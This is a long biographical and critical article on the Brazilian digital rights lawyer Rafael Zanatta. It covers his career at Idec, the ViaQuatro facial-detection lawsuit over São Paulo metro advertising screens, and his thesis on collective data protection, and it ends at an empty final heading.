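# Rafael Zanatta: from consumer and digital rights law to the leadership of Data Privacy Brasil

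## Who is Rafael Zanatta, and how was he trained?

Rafael Augusto Ferreira Zanatta is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher who works on digital rights, the field of law and activism concerned with how companies and governments may treat people online and use information about them. He is executive director of Data Privacy Brasil, an organisation that teaches, researches and campaigns on data protection. He previously worked for Idec, the Brazilian Institute of Consumer Defence, and for InternetLab, a research centre on law and technology. Much of his later writing is about the collective defence of personal data, the idea that a group or society at large, not just the individual concerned, can go to court over the misuse of data.

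Most of the dates for his early career come from the note on the editors in Zanatta, Paula and Kira's *Economias do Compartilhamento e o Direito* (2017), a book on sharing economies and the law. His official biography at Data Privacy Brasil lists the same degrees without years.

| When | Degree, post or work |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Law degree, State University of Maringá |
| 2013 | Research grants at the Fundação Getulio Vargas law school and at Ipea, the federal institute for applied economic research |
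| 2014 | Master's in philosophy and general theory of law, University of São Paulo |
| Undated, by 2017 | Master's in law and political economy, University of Turin |
| 2015–2016 | Leads InternetLab's research on the sharing economy |
| Until at least May 2018 | Digital rights work at Idec |
| Under way in May 2018 | Doctorate, Institute of Energy and Environment, University of São Paulo |
| Undated | Research fellowship at The New School, New York |
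| 2023 | Book on the collective protection of personal data in Brazil |
| 2026 | Executive director of Data Privacy Brasil, whose research association dates from 2020 |

### The law behind his work

Brazil had no general statute on personal data until August 2018, when the president signed the General Data Protection Law (Law 13.709, or LGPD). Most of it took effect only in September 2020. Before then, lawyers challenging a company's use of data had to rely on laws from other fields. They could use the Consumer Defence Code of 1990, which lets consumers see the files that businesses keep on them and demand corrections. They could also use the Marco Civil da Internet, a 2014 law on the rights and duties of internet users and providers, which requires providers to get a user's free, express and informed consent before passing personal data to third parties. The LGPD put companies and public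 bodies under one set of rules for handling data, which the ANPD, the national data protection regulator, enforces.

Someone whose data a company has misused can sue alone, but the loss is often too small to justify a lawsuit. Brazilian law therefore lets an association, a prosecutor or a public defender bring a public civil action on behalf of a group or the public. The judge can order the defendant to stop and can award collective moral damages, which is money for harm to a community's values, without proof of loss by each person.

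The remedies a claimant can seek depend on the kind of right at stake, and Article 81 of the Consumer Defence Code defines three. A diffuse right, such as the right to clean air, is indivisible and belongs to an open, undefined group of people. Nobody can list everyone who breathes the air, and a court can't have it cleaned for one resident but not the neighbours. A collective right, in the Code's narrow sense, is also indivisible, but its holders form a definite group because they share a legal relationship. For example, if a bank's standard contract contains an unlawful clause, striking it out frees all the customers bound by it. "Homogeneous individual" rights are ordinary personal claims with the same cause. If a phone company overcharges a million subscribers, each has a separate loss, but the law lets one association sue for all of them so that they don't have to sue individually.

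### Maringá, São Paulo and Turin

Zanatta studied law in Maringá, in the southern state of Paraná, where he also held an undergraduate research grant. He then moved to the University of São Paulo (USP). The 2017 note lists his degree there as a master's in law. Later biographies, including *Rafael Augusto Ferreira Zanatta* in the Brazilian research directory BrCris, specify philosophy and general theory of law.

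None of these biographies gives the title of his dissertation or the name of his supervisor, so his papers from those years are a better guide to his interests. His 2011 paper *Direito e desenvolvimento no século XXI* is about "law and development", the study of how legal systems help or hinder economic growth. He followed the American legal scholar David Trubek in dividing the twentieth century into two periods. In the first, a developmental state used law to steer the economy. In the second, under neoliberal policy, law served as protection against the state. In the subtitle, he asks whether a third period is coming.

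He was also already involved with internet law. According to the 2017 note, he coordinated USP's Law, Internet and Society centre in 2013, but *Rafael Zanatta*, a biography on a European Data Protection Supervisor website, lists him only as a member. He was also a teaching assistant in legal sociology for law students and in legal institutions for economists.

Zanatta held his LLM from Turin by 2017, but the biographies don't give a more precise date. Data Privacy Brasil and Tech Policy Press' *Rafael Zanatta* list its subject as law and political economy, while EDPS and BrCris list it as law and economics. These are probably two names for the same programme.

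### From a seed fund to the sharing economy

Zanatta joined "Globalization, Lawyers and Emerging Economies", a project with Harvard, at the São Paulo law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian teaching and research institution. The school also published his working paper *The role of law and public-private collaboration in promoting innovative firms* (Zanatta, 2014), which examined the Criatec Fund. Brazil's development bank, the BNDES, created this venture capital fund in 2007 to invest in innovative firms and left its management to a private company. Zanatta used interviews to return to the law-and-development question for this one fund, asking what law contributed to its structure, regulation and contracts.

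Zanatta led the research for InternetLab's project on the sharing economy and its regulation, which ran from 2014 to 2016 with money from the Ford Foundation. He held this role in 2015 and 2016, according to Necchi (2018), a report of one of his talks. The work overlapped with his time at Idec.

The 2017 book came out of this project. Its editors complained that Brazilian scholars had written little on the subject and that journalists were mostly copying foreign stories. Zanatta co-edited the book, wrote one chapter alone, and wrote another with his co-editors about how very large cities regulated individual transport after Uber arrived. He also interviewed Ricardo Abramovay, a professor at the USP institute where Zanatta did his doctorate.

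His own chapter explains how the meaning of "sharing" became confused. Anthropologists had long used the word for exchange based on obligation and solidarity, a usage Zanatta traces to Marcel Mauss's 1925 essay on the gift. In the 2000s the legal scholar Yochai Benkler and the Belgian activist Michel Bauwens moved the discussion to the internet and to production, where strangers write an encyclopedia or free software together without wages or managers. After the 2008 financial crisis, Rachel Botsman and Roo Rogers popularised "collaborative consumption", the renting and reuse of things that people already own. The press soon conflated the two ideas, and investors rushed to fund the companies involved. Zanatta tabulates Airbnb's funding rounds, from 20,000 dollars in January 2009 to 1.5 billion in June 2015. By then "the sharing economy" meant a way of consuming, and the term no longer covered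 production.

Other critics wanted to narrow the term. Giana Eckhardt and Fleura Bardhi argued that once a company mediates the exchange, people are buying access and not sharing. Toon Meelen and Koen Frenken kept the label for consumers who lend each other idle physical goods, which lets Airbnb in and shuts Uber out. Zanatta went the other way and proposed a plural, "sharing economies", for any social and economic system that uses information technology to share resources, whether for consumption or for production. He then sorted these systems by the kind of resource and the purpose of sharing it:

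| | Material resources | Immaterial resources |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing to consume | Airbnb (apartments) | SoundCloud (music) |
| Sharing to produce | Fabrication laboratories (hardware) | Open software (programming) |

He concedes that the categories overlap. A musician may build a new song on one they have listened to, and a fabrication laboratory shares designs as well as machines. The grid also leaves out who controls the platform, which matters more. Uber's drivers and passengers supply all of its activity but have no say in its prices or rules, whereas the members of a cooperative platform would own it and vote.

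Using the plural does not solve every problem. Zanatta notes that the sociologist Juliet Schor's typology can be criticized as too broad because it includes platforms where people merely sell each other services. His own scheme has the same problem, since it still includes Uber, but it makes ownership part of the definition and gives lawyers more to consider than ride-hailing and room rentals. He deliberately left working conditions to another contributor, though a critic of Uber might well have started with them.

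### Platform cooperativism

Platform cooperativism is the proposal that workers or users should own and democratically run the websites and apps through which they trade. Trebor Scholz, a scholar at The New School, set it out in a 2014 essay as an alternative to companies like Uber. He called for collective ownership, one vote per member, a mission to create jobs, health insurance and pension funds, and respect for workers' dignity. Zanatta's examples include Resonate, a music streaming service from Berlin owned by its musicians. According to Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2016), a seminar that Scholz held in November 2015 with dozens of activists, scholars and cooperative members consolidated the project.

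Zanatta at first worked to introduce the idea to Portuguese-language readers. In an article for the alternative news site Outras Palavras, Zanatta (2016) attacked technology companies for taking over the word "sharing" and complained that Brazilian universities were ignoring the dispute despite their long record of research on cooperatives. He promised readers introductory essays and translations of the main texts.

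Zanatta then translated Scholz's *Platform Cooperativism* and added comments for the Brazilian edition, which the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation published with two independent presses. The translation probably dates from 2016, the year given in the library record of Scholz's *Cooperativismo de plataforma* (2016) and in Zanatta's own later account. His biography at the Platform Cooperativism Consortium gives 2017, perhaps because an adapted chapter, Scholz (2017), was circulating online in April of that year.

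Some years later, while still a doctoral candidate, Zanatta went back to see what had become of the idea. He wrote *Building Platform Cooperatives in Brazil* for The New School's institute on the cooperative digital economy, drawing on existing research, Twitter and YouTube, interviews and focus groups. The technology institute ITS Rio hosts a Portuguese version from July 2022.

He argues that Brazil has two kinds of platform cooperativism. One operates within the official system under the Organisation of Brazilian Cooperatives (OCB), which has held a legal monopoly on representing cooperatives since the military dictatorship. From about 2018, its leaders took up platforms as a form of innovation, with study trips to New York and hackathons. The other consists of small collectives with little money, such as Cataki, an app that connects waste pickers with people who have recyclables to give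 away. These collectives want an answer to what Brazilians call the "uberisation" of work.

The gap between the two was clear in 2020, when delivery workers stopped work in the protests known as the Breque dos Apps. Fifteen of them set up a basic cooperative over WhatsApp, charging 15 reais for a delivery of five kilometres and one real for each extra kilometre. It did not become a working app in the following months. A prototype could cost a million reais, and Zanatta found no sign that the OCB had created a fund to help.

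Brazilian law was also an obstacle to platform cooperatives. Cooperatives need a minimum number of members, the rules for work cooperatives assume that everyone does much the same job, and outside investors cannot buy a stake. Zanatta describes the result as an "escape from cooperativism". He lists eight emerging projects that researchers had classed as platform cooperatives, but only two are legally cooperatives. The founders of AppJusto, a delivery service, considered forming a cooperative but chose a limited company and released their code for anyone to reuse.

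This legal finding is stronger than his other main claim, that the two sectors are slowly connecting. His evidence for that claim is largely joint events, publications and shared supporters, and he says the sectors may never support each other. He was also writing partly about his own past, since he helped with three of the four early efforts he credits with spreading the idea in Brazil (the Outras Palavras essays, the translation and the InternetLab book).

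The Consortium calls him a former research fellow of The New School's institute, and other biographies call him a visiting researcher there. None gives dates, but if the study came out of the fellowship, he was probably there around 2021 or 2022, since it covers events up to November 2021.

Well before that, his work on platforms had led him to personal data. In the May 2018 talk that Necchi reports, Zanatta said there was no sharing in the so-called sharing economy, and he also found the term "platform capitalism" misleading. He drew on the economist Nick Srnicek, who sees platforms as well suited to capturing personal data and extracting value from it, and on Shoshana Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism", in which companies profit by predicting and changing behaviour. He also said that activism influences what he chooses to study. At the time he was leading Idec's digital rights programme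 and coordinating a campaign for a data protection law.

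## What did he do at Idec?

Idec defends consumers through research, lobbying and lawsuits. Zanatta counts more than 300 public civil actions that it has brought across the country, twelve of them on telecoms and digital rights, in his doctoral thesis, *A proteção coletiva dos dados pessoais no Brasil* (2022). He was a policy analyst there by 2015 and later led its digital rights programme. His profile for that year's Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations conference, lists his subjects as personal data, internet regulation and net neutrality, the principle that providers must treat all internet traffic alike.

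He also sat on two public bodies. According to his biography at CPDP, a data protection conference, he belonged to the consumer council of Anatel, the federal telecoms regulator, from 2015 to 2018. The 2015 profile calls it a committee for the defence of users and says he represented civil society on it. The other body was a Ministry of Justice working group on telecoms and consumer rights. The CPDP biography dates his membership to 2016, but the 2015 profile already mentions it.

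None of his biographies gives the date he left Idec. In July 2019, the news article *São Paulo Metro Plans to Use Face Recognition Technology* (Lobel, 2019) described him as a researcher at Lavits, a Latin American network of scholars who study surveillance. This suggests he had left Idec by then, though he could have belonged to both. His biography at the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, places his Idec job before the founding of the Data Privacy Brasil Research Association in 2020.

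### Data caps on home broadband

In February 2016 Vivo, one of Brazil's largest telecoms companies, announced monthly data caps for fixed broadband. Brazilians were used to caps on their mobile phones, but they usually paid for home internet by speed and used as much as they liked. Under a cap, a household that used up its data could lose its connection or have it slowed until the next month. Idec discussed the announcement with online activists, and the Ministry of Justice working group took up the problem on 26 February.

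Zanatta presented Idec's position at a Senate hearing on 3 May. In his slides (Zanatta, 2016, *Audiência Pública do Senado Federal*), he cites Article 39 of the Consumer Defence Code, which lists abusive commercial practices, and argues that the companies had no just cause to change their contracts. He also relies on Article 7, IV of the Marco Civil, which forbids a provider to suspend someone's connection unless the person owes money for using it. A customer who has paid the bill and used up the cap owes nothing, so cutting them off would be illegal. He also accuses the companies of abusing their economic power under the 2011 competition law.

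These arguments don't apply to every cap. The one about changed contracts protects only existing customers, because someone who signs up for a capped plan has no earlier contract for the company to alter. A provider that only slows the connection can reply that it hasn't suspended anything. Anatel's Resolution 614 of 2013 was another obstacle, because it allowed capped plans. Zanatta therefore wanted Anatel to revoke parts of the resolution. He also wanted it to study, with broad public participation, how caps would affect things like jobs and education before it made new rules. He thought the Marco Civil was sufficient if interpreted correctly, so he did not want Congress to amend it. In the longer term he wanted a new legal regime that would treat broadband as an essential service, available everywhere at a moderate price.

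He also listed what he called the companies' false arguments: that only caps could solve network congestion, that caps were a worldwide trend, and that poorer consumers would benefit. The last argument deserves an answer, because when everyone pays one price for unlimited use, people who use little help pay for those who use a lot. He gave no reason in the slides for calling it false, though he may have explained it aloud.

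In late April, Anatel's board had already barred providers from cutting off customers who reached a cap, slowing their connections or charging them extra. The ban was to last while Anatel studied the matter, with no end date. But Resolution 614 remained in force, so Anatel had still not granted what Zanatta was asking for. He was also publicly criticising Anatel while sitting on its consumer council. He evidently saw no conflict in this, as his slides list "social control" of Anatel among Idec's tasks.

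### The coalition and the campaign for a data protection law

In June 2016, a month after the hearing, digital rights organisations founded the Coalizão Direitos na Rede at the Brazilian Internet Forum. Many of them had worked together to defend the Marco Civil. According to Zanatta's thesis, the coalition began with 12 members and had almost 60 by mid-2022.

Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Rafael Zanatta to its Board of Directors* (2025) names him as one of the founders. The members were organisations, so he presumably took part on Idec's behalf. His own account of the founding doesn't mention him.

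The coalition's largest early task was the bill that became the LGPD. In 2017 civil society groups launched a campaign called *Seus Dados São Você* ("Your Data Are You"). They followed the drafting with Orlando Silva, the deputy in charge of the text, spoke at public hearings, wrote technical notes, made videos and sent messages to members of Congress. Zanatta coordinated campaigning for the law from Idec, and Global Network Initiative credits him with actively participating in the drafting. Since Congress wrote the law, this probably means he commented on drafts and pressed for changes.

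One of the last disputes was about biometric data, or measurements of the body such as fingerprints or the shape of a face. The bill classed them as sensitive data, which gets extra protection. In May 2018 Zanatta told CityLab (2018), a news site about cities, that companies were lobbying to remove biometric data from this category. If they succeeded, he said, they could collect it without consent or a report on the risks to privacy. They failed, and Article 5 of the LGPD lists biometric data as sensitive. Many organisations wanted this result, so Zanatta does not deserve sole credit for it.

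### The screens on the Yellow Line

While Congress was still debating the bill, ViaQuatro, the private operator of São Paulo's metro Line 4 (Yellow), was already analysing passengers' faces. It had installed "interactive digital doors" on its platforms, which were screens that showed advertisements to waiting passengers and had cameras to monitor their reactions. CityLab found them in three stations in May 2018. By the end of August they were in seven: Luz, República, Paulista, Fradique Coutinho, Faria Lima, Pinheiros and Butantã. The line carried about 700,000 passengers every weekday.

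The software came from the company AdMobilize. According to the technical description that ViaQuatro later gave in court, it searched the live video for human faces and counted each one as an "impression". When someone looked towards the camera, the program compared certain points on the face with its models of age, gender and emotion. The emotions were happy, dissatisfied, surprised and neutral in one of the company's descriptions, and anger, joy and neutrality in another. Alana (2019), a children's rights organisation that later joined the case, quotes both lists and gives the age groups as child, young person and adult.

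Harald Zwetkoff, ViaQuatro's president, told CityLab that this was a one-year experiment with two advertisers, the electronics company LG and the drug company Hypera Pharma. He said the system neither identified passengers nor stored their images. In an April press release, he had said that the doors could help to increase sales, a statement the state prosecutors' office quotes in its opinion on the case (Ministério Público do Estado de São Paulo, 2018).

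A Lavits researcher noticed a ViaQuatro press release and told Idec. For three months Idec investigated the doors with journalism researchers from Lavits and law students from USP. They came to see the system as a forced opinion poll. Passengers on the platform did not know it was gauging their reactions to advertisements, so they could not refuse as they could with a market researcher.

Zanatta told CityLab in May that the Marco Civil protected people who used internet apps, but that no law covered people whose data a company collected on a subway platform. He and his colleagues were preparing a public civil action based on consumer law. They planned to argue that the operator was abusing its power over passengers, who had little choice but to stand in front of the cameras.

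Most of the new LGPD was not yet in force when Idec sued, so Idec found a firmer basis in Law 13.460 of 2017, which gives users of public services a right to the protection of their personal information. The metro was still a public service, although a private company ran the line. Zanatta regards this as the main step in showing that the doors were illegal. Idec also claimed under the Consumer Defence Code that the practice was abusive and that ViaQuatro had failed to inform passengers.

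### Idec v. ViaQuatro

Idec filed the suit on 30 August 2018. It asked the court to bar ViaQuatro from collecting biometric data without passengers' consent and to make the company provide a way to give consent, such as a QR code or an app. It also sought damages for individual passengers and at least 100 million reais in collective damages for the Diffuse Rights Fund, which is public and pays for projects in areas such as consumer protection. To publicise the case, Idec gave the story first to the news site The Intercept Brasil.

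Idec also sought an urgent order to stop the cameras, and the state prosecutor's office, the Ministério Público do Estado de São Paulo, supported the request on 13 September. The office found no sign that ViaQuatro had asked anyone for consent, and said the company had placed the cameras where passengers looking at the advertisements would not notice them. Judge Adriana Cardoso granted the injunction the next day. ViaQuatro had 48 hours to switch the cameras off or pay 50,000 reais a day, and its staff covered the lenses with black tape.

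ViaQuatro's defence depended on the difference between recognising a face and detecting one. Facial recognition identifies a person, usually by matching their face against stored images. ViaQuatro said that its system only detected faces, classified them and kept the totals. If the same passenger looked at a screen on Monday and Tuesday, the system would count two people. The company therefore argued that it handled no personal data and did not need consent.

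Idec gathered allies to answer this. The state Public Defender's Office joined as a co-plaintiff. Alana argued that ViaQuatro must not use children for advertising research. The research institute IRIS wrote a technical opinion, *Public Civil Action IDEC vs. ViaQuatro* (2019). According to Zanatta's summary, IRIS argued that a computer that analyses a face for a few milliseconds is still processing personal data, and that ViaQuatro's evidence was too superficial to show that it had anonymised the data.

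Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição decided the case on 7 May 2021. Her ruling is available in English as State of São Paulo Court of Appeals' *Judgment* (2021), although hers was the court of first instance. She held that ViaQuatro had to prove that its system stored no personal data, and had not done so. The company had never asked for an expert to examine the actual equipment. She also relied on ViaQuatro's admission that it detected passengers' faces for statistics, which it had done for commercial gain without telling them. She wrote that even detection "seems to already touch the concept of biometric data". Although the company had installed the doors before the LGPD was in force, she applied that law to her orders because they concerned future conduct. Idec therefore benefited from the classification that companies had lobbied against in 2018.

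The judge ordered ViaQuatro not to collect passengers' images or other personal data without consent, and awarded 100,000 reais in collective moral damages. Idec had asked for 100 million, but she thought that amount might harm the service or push up fares. In setting the lower amount, she also considered that nobody had proved that the company shared images or stored them permanently, although she had counted the uncertainty about storage against ViaQuatro when deciding whether it was liable.

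Both sides appealed, according to *IDEC vs. Via Quatro*, a case summary from Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression. On 10 May 2023 the São Paulo Court of Justice raised the award to 500,000 reais (Idec, 2023), or about 70 centavos for each passenger on an ordinary weekday. ViaQuatro could still appeal at that point.

### The same screens in another lawsuit

Three people had sued ViaQuatro a few months before Idec did. One was Victor Hugo Pereira Gonçalves, the founder of Sigilo, a data protection organisation. The three lost at first instance and again on appeal.

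| | The individual suit | Idec's public civil action |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Three people | Idec, later with the Public Defender's Office |
| Main laws | Marco Civil | Consumer Defence Code and the 2017 law on users of public services |
| Expert report on the doors | Part of the evidence | Excluded by the judge |
| Damages | None | R$100,000, later R$500,000 |

The appeal judges in the individual case found no proof that ViaQuatro had stored sensitive data, suffered a security breach or otherwise injured the claimants. For Zanatta, Idec succeeded because it objected to the compulsory collection itself, which did nothing for the transport service and turned the public into raw material for someone else's business. Idec therefore did not need to show that the cameras had hurt any particular passenger. An order to switch off the cameras protects everyone on the platform at once, so the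 claim fits the definition of a diffuse right.

This explanation is persuasive, but the two cases also differed in their evidence. In the individual suit, an expert had produced a report on the doors. ViaQuatro tried to use it against Idec, but Judge Conceição refused because Idec had not been able to question the expert. She added that the expert had tested identical equipment, not the actual doors. ViaQuatro therefore lacked its best technical evidence in the second case. Zanatta also says that the debate did not get stuck on anonymisation and storage, but storage still affected the amount of damages.

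He finds one error in Idec's strategy, which is that it also claimed damages for individual passengers. The judge rejected this claim because Idec had given no figures for passengers' losses and no way to calculate them. She also thought it overlapped with the claim for collective moral damages. Seeking damages for individuals brought back the question of personal loss, which had caused the individual suit to fail and which the collective claim was designed to avoid.

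Zanatta thinks the reasoning could be useful well beyond the metro. He compares the case with one in which New Mexico's attorney general sued Google over schoolchildren's data and lost because he could not show concrete harm to them. Zanatta argues that children in a public school system are also an open and changing group, so a Brazilian court could treat their data as a diffuse right. The court would then have to decide whether a company may profit from what it learns about the children as a group, even if it never looks at any one child's file.

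He was judging a case that he had helped to prepare for his former employer. His acknowledgements thank Idec, but his account of the lawsuit doesn't mention his own work on it. He cites the CityLab article and its interviews with people from InternetLab and Idec without saying that he was the Idec interviewee. His criticism of the damages claim shows some independence, but a reader of that chapter alone would not know how closely he had been involved in the case.

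### How much of the case was his?

The IAPP biography says that Zanatta "led pioneering privacy class actions" at Idec. The best evidence for his part in this one is a May 2018 CityLab report that he and his colleagues were working out the legal details of the suit. He also ran the programme that covered the subject. But Idec has a separate legal department that prepares new cases and follows them through the courts. Neither the prosecutor's opinion nor the 2021 judgment names him, which is weak evidence against a leading role because such documents mainly concern the parties, not their staff.

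We can therefore say that he helped to plan the ViaQuatro suit, but not that he argued it in court. He had left Idec before the 2021 judgment, and when the award rose in 2023, Idec quoted Luã Cruz, from its telecoms and digital rights programme, and Lucas Sammachi Fracca, the lawyer following the case. The biography refers to more than one action, which is harder to support because it doesn't name the others. Its word "pioneering" is fairer. Global Freedom of Expression calls the ViaQuatro suit the first case about facial recognition on public transport. This overlooks the earlier individual suit, but only Idec's succeeded.

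## What did his doctoral research argue?

Zanatta is a lawyer, but his doctorate is in environmental science. He earned it at USP's Institute of Energy and Environment under Ricardo Abramovay, a philosopher by training who taught economics. Abramovay invited him there in 2017 to study the regulation of the "informational environment". They took the comparison with nature seriously and asked whether fair rules for the flow of data could count as a form of environmental protection, and whether data might be a new kind of common good.

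The thesis is dated 2022, but Zanatta defended it in February 2023, and the university's record gives August 2023 as the date of online publication. Three of the five outside examiners were data protection and internet lawyers, and the other two worked across political science and sociology.

He also took a course in privacy law and policy at the University of Amsterdam, on a scholarship he credits to the Open Society Foundations. One of his teachers was Neil Richards, an American scholar who wants privacy law to pay more attention to relations of power. BrCris describes the course as a "period of study" at the university's Institute for Information Law, but his thesis acknowledgements mention only the course.

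### People whom an algorithm groups together

Data protection law gives most of its rights, such as consent and correction, to individuals. The thesis examines the tension between this individual side and a collective one in Brazil. Companies often care little about any one person because they profit from patterns across thousands of people. Zanatta borrows an image from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who compares us to sardines that each think the net is meant for them, when the fisherman wants the whole shoal.

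In Zanatta's example, a company could combine the filters people use on Instagram photographs with song lyrics from Spotify and searches for tranquillisers, and conclude that certain people are probably depressed, although no doctor has diagnosed them. If an algorithm also found that such people were more likely to drink, an advertiser could show them alcohol advertisements every day. These people don't know each other or know that they belong to a group. If one of them found out and got their record deleted, the advertising would continue for the rest.

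Zanatta thinks this would be abusive and would harm the group itself. In the 2023 book based on the thesis, he coins the term "algorithmic diffuse interest" for what the group's members share. The legal category of diffuse interests doesn't fit perfectly, because the company can list everyone it has classified as depressed, so the group isn't open. Zanatta accepts that a claim for all WhatsApp users in Brazil would concern a collective right in the narrow sense, because they all have a contract with the same company. A judge might say the same of people whom a platform sorts into groups.

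### The earlier work on risk

Before the thesis took this shape, Zanatta had approached the subject through risk. In a 2018 article on the website of the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (IHU), he quotes his own essay, written for a Brazilian research network on internet governance, about what he calls *risquificação*, roughly "riskification". Under a law built on consent, the test is whether each person agreed to the use of their data. Under riskification, companies must also manage dangers before anyone is harmed, an independent authority oversees them, and associations can sue on behalf of groups. Zanatta thought the balance between risk and innovation should be negotiated collectively.

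Zanatta (2018) brought a practical version of this to Congress in slides that he presented for Idec in the Chamber of Deputies in May 2018. He asked for more emphasis on controlling risk and for the future data protection authority to be able to define high-risk situations, in which companies would have to assess the likely impact more carefully. *A proteção de dados pessoais e seus desafios regulatórios* (2019), an article by others in USP's law journal, similarly treats risk regulation as a collective supplement to individual control.

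Risk is less prominent in the thesis. Zanatta first described his topic as the "collectivisation" of data protection, a word he had paired with "riskification" in 2018. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor who examined the project in 2020, advised him to focus less on how to protect these rights and more on what kind of rights they are. Zanatta kept the impact assessment after this change of focus, as something that citizens might demand together.

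### The four "vectors"

Zanatta follows the tension between the individual and the collective along four lines of Brazilian history, which he calls vectors.

He begins with the double nature of data protection since the 1970s. In 1976 the military government announced Renape, a plan to merge the country's civil records into one national register. Data processing workers and the Brazilian Bar Association objected. In November 1977 José Roberto Faria Lima, a deputy from the pro-government party who had worked for IBM, introduced a data protection bill. It failed, as did several federal bills in the 1980s. Zanatta wants to correct what he calls the "meteor effect", the belief that data protection arrived suddenly and recently from Europe. He also argues that the early critics cared about due process and democracy as well as private life, though he concedes that they did not develop this into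 a theory. The evidence for this claim is stronger in the Bar Association's debates than in the case of Faria Lima, who spoke mainly of individual freedom and intimacy.

The next vector is the legacy of diffuse rights. The Public Civil Action Law of 1985 and the Consumer Defence Code gave Brazil strong collective lawsuits long before the LGPD. Europe, by contrast, already had decades of data protection law when the European Union adopted a directive on collective consumer actions in November 2020. Zanatta argues that by the time Brazilians drafted the LGPD, it was almost inevitable that the law would allow collective lawsuits.

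He then turns to the dispute over the LGPD in Congress between 2012 and 2018. Companies and civil society groups disagreed about what counted as personal data, whether the law should cover anonymous data, and how it should treat profiling, the sorting of people by predicted traits or behaviour. Campaigners also wanted a collective right to demand impact assessments. In Zanatta's judgement, the resulting law lets a wide range of parties sue but gives people only limited rights that they can exercise together.

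The last topic is public interest litigation. Prosecutors, public defenders and associations were already suing over personal data before the ANPD existed. A well-prepared suit, such as Idec's against ViaQuatro, can persuade judges to accept a wider idea of harm, but a careless one can produce a narrow ruling that companies will cite for years.

Zanatta offers the vectors as aids to interpretation and doesn't try to measure their effects. The legacy of diffuse rights seems to be the most important one. It explains why the LGPD allows collective lawsuits, and without it the litigation could hardly have happened.

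### What he read and whom he asked

| Material | Amount | Use in the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 30 | The early history, the making of the LGPD and the practice of litigation |
| Presentations at hearings in the Chamber of Deputies, December 2016 to August 2017 | 45 | Disagreements over the bill |
| Lobbying documents from companies and business associations, 2015 | 35 (686 pages) | What business wanted from the law |
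| Public civil actions | 20 | How lawyers argued and judges responded |

He also searched newspaper archives and the army library for the early history. He and a research assistant found the lawsuits through search engines, interviews and 302 news items that InternetLab had collected. They then compared the claims, defences and rulings, where available.

Zanatta reports rounds of eight, fourteen and twelve interviews, which make 34, but gives the total as 30, perhaps because some people took part in more than one round. More importantly, he chose 20 lawsuits that he considered paradigmatic, so they are good evidence of how arguments succeed or fail, but not of how often collective claims win. He also left out constitutional cases in the Supreme Court, criminal justice and employment disputes.

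### Two hypotheses that failed

Zanatta argued that the collective side of data protection was old, and that a later emphasis on privacy notices and individual consent had pushed it aside. He had first thought it was fairly new, a response to profiling and the power of large platforms, but then he found it in the field's founding books. In 1973, the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà had warned that people who must hand over data to receive a public service cannot properly contest this as isolated individuals.

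He also expected to find that businesses had fought collective lawsuits during the making of the LGPD, as research on corporate lobbying in Europe and North America suggested. He found no such campaign in the lobbying documents. A prosecutor told him that it would have been useless, because companies would have had to challenge the Code of Civil Procedure, the Consumer Defence Code and the whole history of collective lawsuits in Brazil. Companies instead lobbied for measures such as more legal grounds for using data without consent and a rule that they should pay damages only when at fault. Some even used collective lawsuits as an argument against creating a data protection authority.

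This is the most interesting finding in the thesis, though it rests largely on what companies were willing to put in writing. Zanatta attributes their silence to the strength of the Brazilian tradition, but they may instead not have feared these lawsuits much, since his chapter on the courts describes several that companies won.

The finding also makes it harder to accept his conclusion that activists, academics and officials secured a law open to the collective side of data protection. That may be true of the disputes over anonymous data and profiling, but nobody fought over collective lawsuits, so they can't have won that point.

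### Adecc v. Facebook

In December 2018 Adecc, a consumer and citizens' association in Mato Grosso do Sul, sued Facebook over a data leak that affected 50 million users. It wanted Facebook to notify every user, explain its permissions more clearly and make its terms comply with Brazilian law. It also asked for at least 10 million reais in collective moral damages.

The judge, David Gomes Filho, refused to grant urgent orders in April 2019. Facebook had already told its users about the leak and said that the federal consumer authority was investigating. He remarked that society knew that using the internet carried a risk of leaks. In November he dismissed the case because Adecc was not entitled to bring it. Adecc's statute covered everything from consumer rights to the environment and a "culture of peace", and he saw no record of consistent work in defence of collective interests. Zanatta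 disagrees because he has little doubt that consumer protection was one of Adecc's purposes.

He also thinks Adecc chose a difficult claim. Some scholars see leaks as causing separate individual losses, and it is hard to show that every leak offends the values of a whole community. He contrasts the case with one in Rio de Janeiro, where prosecutors won 500,000 reais in collective moral damages from BV Financeira and other companies. In that case, anyone with a search engine could find customers' addresses, financial details and car models for about three months, which made fraud easy. Facebook had reacted quickly, and Adecc had no comparable argument about what criminals could do with the data.

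The judge ended the case without deciding whether the harm was grave enough for collective moral damages, though Zanatta writes that the court was not convinced it was.

The dismissal also fits poorly with Zanatta's overall conclusion that Brazil's procedural tools are well advanced and that the main obstacles are theoretical, because judges still think of privacy as a matter for individuals. Adecc lost on procedure, and so did Sigilo, which sued the digital bank Nubank in 2020 over its use of personal data to find customers. A judge held that Sigilo had no standing and fined it for litigating in bad faith, a finding on which Zanatta takes no position. A better theory of collective harm would not have solved either association's procedural problem.

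### His remedies

Zanatta's practical advice deals with that hurdle better than his theory does. He wants associations to investigate for months before they sue, and to work with computing researchers, prosecutors and public defenders. He also wants them to sue together, since a judge is less likely to doubt the motives of a coalition. Adecc and Sigilo had both acted alone, and Sigilo had started from a post on Twitter.

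Zanatta advises associations to ask first for an order to stop the unlawful practice, because this doesn't require proof of damage. Claims for individual compensation are riskier. In *Lloyd v. Google*, a case about the tracking of iPhone users, the claimant sought £750 for each user, but in 2021 the UK Supreme Court refused to presume that they had all suffered the same harm. Companies' lawyers in Brazil now cite that ruling. Zanatta therefore advises associations to keep individual and diffuse claims separate.

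In the alcohol example, an association could ask a court to stop the targeting without proving that anyone had drunk more because of it. The association would still have to discover the targeting, which is why Zanatta wants computing researchers involved. An order to stop is much less useful after a leak like Facebook's, because the data is already exposed.

He takes as his model a lawsuit over facial recognition on São Paulo's other metro lines. In 2020 public defenders and civil society groups first went to court to obtain documents, and learned that the metro company had not assessed how its planned system would affect passengers' data. They sued in March 2022. A judge allowed the company to install the new cameras but not to use them for facial recognition, and an appeal judge upheld her order in April. The preparation was impressive, but both rulings were provisional.

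For the longer term, Zanatta calls for training on how profiling harms groups, and for new theories of harm that don't depend on an intrusion into one person's life.

### Studying his own movement

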